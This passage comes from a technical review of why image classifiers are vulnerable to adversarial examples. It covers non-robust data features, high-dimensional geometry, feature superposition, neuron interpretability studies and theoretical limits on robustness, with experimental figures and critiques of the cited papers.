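Their theoretical model shows why ordinary training would rely on such features. Suppose a classifier receives two independent measurements with normally distributed noise. Measurement A averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier using only A would be right 84% of the time, and one using only B would be right 98% of the time.

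The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 40. This classifier is right 99% of the time. But a typical positive example scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering B by 0.125 brings the score to zero. If the classifier used only A, the attacker would need to lower A by 1. The ordinary training objective does not favour A for being harder to attack.

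### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a new label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always changing "cat" to "deer".
3. They altered the image slightly, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network gave it the new label.
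4. They saved the altered image with that label. To a person it still showed a cat, so the label looked wrong.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone, using ordinary training, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
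| Attacked images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the strongest evidence, because the new network would have labelled clean cats as deer if it had learned what cats look like to people. To label them correctly, it must have learned a pattern that occurs both in the tiny changes and in ordinary photographs.

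This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned best from the fixed-rule images.

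In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. Using an adversarially trained network, they altered unrelated images until the network's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the training images. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a new network some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this and got 42.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% from adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, so the procedure had not removed them all.

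### Objections and replies

The journal *Distill* published several responses to the relabelling experiment, along with the original team's replies.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attacks had also added faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label. Under random relabelling, the original values cancel out on average, but the shifts point towards the new labels, so a network can learn from them. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten features known to be robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Visible features may therefore account for a substantial part of the 63.3%. When trained on the fixed-rule set, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and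 colleagues, 2019), the team replied that they had designed the fixed-rule set partly to rule out this leakage.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without an attack. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two passes through CIFAR-10, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. The new network scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network's outputs pass on what it has learned to another.

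Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had proposed this same transfer of features. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and the new network would learn to associate green with frogs. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but it doesn't show that the perturbations in the original experiment were uninformative, because in the fixed-rule set the visible content pointed to the wrong answer.

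*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most important objection. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for image changes that fooled the target network but left the other ten correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the attacker's chosen label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment, a network trained on his attacks classified only 2.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD attacks. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without containing any pattern that helps classify clean images.

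Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so it became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

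Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They had claimed that fixing defects in the model will not eliminate adversarial examples while useful but fragile features remain, and Nakkiran's experiments do not refute this.

They also replied that networks trained on the fixed-rule set learn the hidden patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results only partly support this, because which kind of pattern dominates seems to depend on the attack. With ℓ2 attacks, his network matched the correct labels on 33.2% of clean images and the shifted labels on 27.3%. With ℓ∞ attacks, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

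### How common are the two types?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many successful attacks use features of the data and how many exploit the quirks of one network, which they call adversarial bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting weights, then scored each attack by how much it changed the copies' average output. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, which suggests a bug. A score near 1 means it changed as much as it would between two clean images, one with the original label and one with the target label.

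On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks with a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255, the budget that most benchmarks use. Nearly all successful PGD attacks on this network at 8/255 therefore affected the copies too.

The two types also respond differently to defences. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work when changed slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate data features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

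This method assumes that an attack that affects all the copies must be using features of the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training procedure, either of which could give them the same flaw, so the score is better evidence that they share a weakness than that the weakness comes from the data.

Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features are useful in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they help networks trained on labelled examples but are of little use under other kinds of training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies clean test images on which ordinary networks do worse than robust ones, and concludes that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attack. Both findings are compatible with the result of the relabelling experiment, which requires only that the features help on average when a network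 learns from labels.

The data account leaves open what most non-robust features are and how a network represents them internally. The theory of superposition, covered in the next section, is an attempt to answer the second question.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The geometric account begins with the few mistakes that even an excellent classifier makes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that had to say which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point was on. An attack that moves a point along its own sphere cannot change its true label, which avoids the labelling problem that affects photographs.

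A network trained on 50 million points from an inner and an outer sphere in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack starting from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this task will have errors close to most points. If p is its accuracy on the inner sphere and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

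Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. At 99.9999% accuracy it is 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance.

This is because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the poles are. Errors would be farthest from the other points if they formed a cap around one pole. But a cap containing 1% of the surface would reach down to a height of only 0.10 above the equator, close to most of the other points.

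Geometry doesn't force the classifier to make errors. A simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. Perfect separation required all 500 of its coefficients to lie between 0.59 and 1. With only a million training points, most of them fell outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). The network still made no errors in 20 million random tests, because coefficients that were too high and too low cancelled out on typical points. But an attacker could pick a direction in which they didn't cancel. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the spheres, though it is very hard to train an ordinary network to be robust on them.

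Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues' own check on MNIST shows that the difference matters. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 away. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, accordingly presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain real adversarial examples by itself.

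### The same pictures with more pixels

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of input dimension using pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. They shrank each picture to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. Attacks on larger pictures generally needed a smaller average squared change per pixel.

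Average squared change exaggerates the effect of dimension because it divides the total squared change by the number of pixel values. For one adversarially trained network on the seed pictures, the average squared change required fell about 30-fold between the smallest and largest sizes, from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, while the number of pixel values rose 39-fold. The total ℓ2 size of the attack therefore increased slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. Spreading the attack over more pixels made it harder to see, but the larger images were no closer to being misclassified in ℓ2 distance.

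The same study found that real image classes violate a condition behind several theorems on the inevitability of adversarial examples. The theorems apply only if each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of images. But each class occupied a tiny share of the space, and that share shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With the measured values, one theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry and data together or from the design of the networks.

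### The images a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, moved the question from the dimension of the data to the dimension of what a network accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

which is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. D is the number of pixel values, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

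They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to increase the network's confidence in a class such as "cat" until it passed 90%. They collected up to a million such images, then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, then

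participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), so the second neighbour is typically twice as far away in one dimension but only 3.5% farther in 20. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

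For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real CIFAR-10 images of a single class, the participation ratio was about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 20. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the participation ratio was above 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for real images. CLIP, a network that matches images to text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

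Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's set for each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the squared gap between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The second term is zero unless the image also lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

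With radii drawn from between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. The expected squared distance is 509 to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and about 13 to a 3,060-dimensional one. The paper gives about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, which does not follow from its formula and these radii. The largest change within the usual 8/255 budget has a squared ℓ2 size of about 3, so a typical attack could not reach even the 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid, and the formula is only a rough illustration.

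The paper then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with 10 for real images. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600 as robustness increased. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

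### Is high dimension a cause or a symptom?

Salvatore and colleagues regard high dimension as the fundamental reason for adversarial examples, but their sampling method could produce the correlation they observed even if dimension had no causal role.

Every sample begins as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. A million of these noise images alone would have a measured dimension (participation ratio) of about 3,063. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough to make it 90% confident, so the final samples are almost identical to the original noise and their measured dimension stays close to 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading, since samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. If a network is hard to fool, the noise has to change a great deal, and the final samples have more in common. The figure of 3,060 may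 therefore mostly reflect how easy the network is to fool.

A set can have a high participation ratio without filling the space. For example, a million scattered points have no volume, but their ratio can be above 3,000. A network also cannot assign more than 90% confidence to two classes at once, so the high-confidence sets for the ten CIFAR-10 classes cannot overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space.

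Confidence is another possible confounder. The robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident. A robust network must therefore be unusually confident to reach a 90% threshold, which could lengthen the path from noise and lower the measured dimension. Rescaling a network's scores would also change which images pass the threshold without affecting the network's robustness.

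The study still adds to the usual robustness tests by showing that ordinary networks are vulnerable around random noise as well as around photographs. When Salvatore and colleagues started from real images instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those measured from noise.

None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of its sets, so the study cannot show whether doing so would make a network more robust. A direct test would be to train networks for lower dimension without using adversarial examples, match their confidence to that of ordinary networks, and run AutoAttack on them. If robust accuracy rose, high dimension would look like a cause of vulnerability. If the dimension fell but the networks were just as easy to fool, lower dimension would look like a side effect of adversarial training.

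## Do they come from how networks pack features together?

Superposition is one proposed mechanism for what happens inside a network when a small change to a picture changes the answer, which neither the data nor the geometry of images explains. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and changing some of them interferes with how it processes others. Experiments show that this can make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the main reason real image classifiers are vulnerable.

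### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 512 activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in that space. The activations h for a picture are then a weighted sum,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present.

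If all the directions are at right angles, the network can read each feature without any disturbance from the others. A space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions. It reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the feature itself, and the rest are interference. Most features are absent from any given ordinary picture, so most interference terms are zero. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features in a combination that ordinary pictures don't contain.

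Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also reported preliminary evidence linking this kind of storage to adversarial examples, but considered it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

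### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to name the largest of three features and has two dimensions to store them in. It puts feature 1 at (1, 0), feature 2 at (0, 1) and feature 3 halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The readouts are

- feature 1: a₁ + 0.71a₃
- feature 2: a₂ + 0.71a₃
- feature 3: a₃ + 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

An input with feature strengths 0.8, 0 and 0.3 has readouts of 1.01, 0.21 and 0.87, so the network correctly identifies feature 1 as the strongest. If an attacker raises feature 2 from 0 to 0.25, the readout for feature 3 rises to 1.04 and the network identifies feature 3 instead, even though the strengths of features 1 and 3 have not changed and feature 1 is still by far the strongest.

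Overlap alone isn't enough for this to happen. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −0.5, and the readout for feature i is

aᵢ − 0.5 × (sum of the other two) = 1.5aᵢ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃).

The last term is the same for all three features, so the largest feature always has the highest readout. This network also stores three features in two dimensions, but an attacker can't change its answer without changing the true answer too. So whether superposition causes mistakes depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

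### Predicting the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues studied a larger version of this task, with up to 90 classes. Each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network uses a matrix W to compress all the inputs, x, into an m-dimensional vector h = Wx. It then gives class c the score w_c · h.

To turn class j into class k, an attacker has to raise the second score relative to the first. Adding δ to the input raises the difference by

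(w_k − w_j) · Wδ = g · δ,  where g = Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best attack within an ℓ2 budget of ε is therefore

δ = ε g / ‖g‖.

In the three-feature network with feature 3 halfway between the others, the best attack from feature 1 to feature 3 changes the inputs in the proportions −0.29, +0.71 and +0.29. Feature 2 changes most, although it is neither the old answer nor the new one. For the input above, an attack with an ℓ2 size of about 0.18 is enough to change the answer from feature 1 to feature 3, while making feature 3 as large as feature 1 in the input would take a change of 0.35.

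The attack depends on the exact arrangement of features. An attack from feature 1 to feature 2 does not change feature 3 if feature 3 lies at (0.71, 0.71), but changes it more than either of the others if it lies at (0.71, −0.71). Stevinson and colleagues point out that networks with either arrangement use the same two dimensions, so one cannot predict the attack from the number of dimensions.

They compared the formula with attacks found by PGD, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was about zero. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. PGD follows gradients, so its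 attacks should nearly match g whether or not the features overlap. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

A comparison that varies the amount of superposition is more persuasive. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Network | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
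| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Robust accuracy was still below 100% in these cases, probably because it also counts ordinary errors and attacks that changed the true label. Having more classes makes the task harder, but that cannot explain most of the drop, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%.

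### Why an attack might work on a second network

The formula may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on dot products between directions, which stay the same if the whole arrangement rotates. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

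The data also matters because correlations between inputs shape how the network arranges features. This account is compatible with non-robust features in the data. A pattern could be useful for classification and also fragile because its direction overlaps with those of other features.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested for causal effects in both directions between feature packing and vulnerability to attack. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then output a reconstruction of all 100. Because there are no classes, the attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible with a change one-tenth the size of an average input.

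They controlled superposition through the data. Across 30 networks, the chance that a given feature was present ranged from 100% down to 10%. They measured superposition as features per dimension, by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions and dividing by the number of hidden units. A fully stored feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature has a length of about 0, so a total above 20 means that features are sharing dimensions. (The paper's formula divides by the number of features instead, which seems to be a slip, because the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

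As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when they stored features as pairs of opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make attacks look weaker, since fewer features are active at once.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary networks and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The three-feature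 case supports this, since both arrangements store 1.5 features per dimension but only one can be fooled.

If the same holds in real networks, a network would have to represent fewer features or have more dimensions to be robust. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs larger networks. But in all these toy experiments, the researchers built the shortage of dimensions into the network. The results show what superposition can do, but not how much of it a real classifier has.

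### Do real image classifiers behave the same way?

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. More superposition should make accurate reconstruction harder. They trained autoencoders on an ordinary ResNet18 and on adversarially trained versions, all classifying ImageNet photographs. With 8, 16 or 32 active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

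Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possibility is that a robust network ignores fragile patterns, so its activations are simpler and vary in fewer ways. Eight features would then capture more of that variation, even if the original features never overlapped. The experiment also tests only how changing robustness affects superposition, because no one can yet switch off superposition in a real network and see whether attacks stop working.

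They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in the network's last stage. Clean images activated about 126 on average and PGD attacks about 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by switching on many overlapping features. But images attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated only 128. The PGD count may also be high because an autoencoder needs more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

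Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They tested whether the class directions in that layer could predict how an attack changes the scores of other classes. For an attack from class s to class t, the predicted effect on class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction for class c. In one case, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. Excluding the source and target classes, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

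The narrow layer itself causes some of this correlation. Because it has only two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so almost any attack that moves those numbers from "truck" towards "car" must disturb the other classes in roughly the predicted way. The prediction also starts too late in the network to explain the main puzzle of why a tiny change in the pixels moves those two numbers so far.

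Robust accuracy in the same networks is a better test. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack barely moved. The figures are also evidence against superposition in the class layer being the main cause. Having one dimension per class removed adversarial examples altogether in the toy task but made almost no difference here. The attack succeeded on about 85% of correctly classified images with ten dimensions and 80% with two. Features in earlier layers may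 still overlap, so this doesn't refute the whole account. A smaller attack budget might also reveal a difference, since with this one the attack fools the network on most images at any width.

A further experiment left out the narrow layer and used stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to capture 95% of its variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities, but this correlation measures how predictable the successful attacks are, not how many attacks succeed.

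Overall, they conclude more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The 120-degree case suggests that superposition is not always sufficient either, because some arrangements of features are safe.

### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons, the units whose activations make up a layer's list of numbers. Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for this, but several researchers challenged that explanation in late 2026.

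In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first described it. The best-known example was a car feature that appeared to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it in 2019, now considers it a misreading because nothing later in the network uses that combination. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

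In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant role, though some have mixed roles. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the one with Gorton.

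These findings weaken the idea, which Gorton and Lewis take seriously, that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. If the neuron layers of image networks contain little superposition, it can't explain much of what happens in those layers. The findings don't weaken the narrower claim that overlapping features can make a network vulnerable.

One reason is that even if each neuron has a single meaning, there can be superposition elsewhere in the network. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, lists ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the overlap of feature directions for the same reason. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in a transformer's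 residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues designed their toy bottleneck to resemble that stream. The final layer of a classifier can also have too few dimensions for all its class directions to be at right angles, even if each neuron has a single meaning. A ResNet-18, for example, reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions.

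The neuron studies also mostly describe ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each piece of text, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations matter little on average, then, but they could matter in the worst case. If a readout overlaps by 0.02 with each of 1,000 other features, and an attacker shifts each of those features by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the readout moves by 1. A neuron with one main function and many weak side effects could allow this kind of attack.

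Researchers disagree about how clean language models are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Cammarata's image networks could provide a more direct test than any of the language models. Researchers could run AutoAttack on the original InceptionV1 and on the version with interpretable neurons, which has the same size and training data. If both are equally easy to fool, tangled neurons are probably not the main problem. If the interpretable version is much more robust, researchers would still have to work out how much of the improvement comes from the interpretable neurons and how much from the other architectural changes.

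## What has been proved about the limits of robustness?

Only a proof can show that every classifier of some kind must fail, because experiments test only existing classifiers. Researchers have found several such proofs since 2018. Each applies to an idealised kind of data, and none rules out a robust classifier for photographs.

### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated images as points in a cube, with n pixel values that run from 0 to 1. They assumed that the classifier labels every point in the cube and gives label c to at most half of it. They also let U be the peak density of class c, compared with images spread evenly over the cube. A random image of class c is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

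1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The proof starts from the points with other labels, which fill at least half the cube. However these points are arranged, almost every point in the cube is close to one of them. The remaining safe points have a total volume of at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), so the fraction of the class's images that lie among them is at most U times that volume.

If ten classes divide the cube evenly, U is 10, and the formula gives at least 99.7% for ε = 1. A change of 1 is small compared with the typical distance between two random images of CIFAR-10 size, which is 22.6.

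Real images are far from evenly spread. For ε = 1.7, the ℓ2 size of a full 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 2 billion. A class would reach that level if its images avoided just 0.7% of the range of each of their 3,072 values. The guarantee is also empty for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even if the images are evenly spread. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can always flip its answer, but an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can do so on only about 6% of the cube.

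The theorem also counts a change as adversarial when it changes the true label. In the ten-class example, even a perfect classifier would fail, because the classes lie so close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish this definition from one that requires the classifier to make a mistake. Theorems that use the second definition, such as the earlier result for two spheres, have to assume that the classifier already makes some errors.

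Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of pixels isn't the main problem. They proved that replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies both the unavoidable ℓ2 distance and the image's own ℓ2 size by b. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although the images have almost the same number of values. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

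### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

In Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), the data have one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

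δ · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the mean, and the sign is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

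No classifier can maximize both standard and robust accuracy on this data. After the attack, a positive example with a correct strong feature looks identical to an ordinary negative example with a wrong one. Ordinary examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right. It therefore gets at least four-fifths of the attacked examples that look like them wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%.

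More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data itself. But the model assumes that no robust feature is right more than 95% of the time, and nobody knows whether that is true of photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of MNIST digits, but also found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training examples were scarce. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy that robust models lose on leaderboards is unavoidable.

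### Why robust learning can need more data

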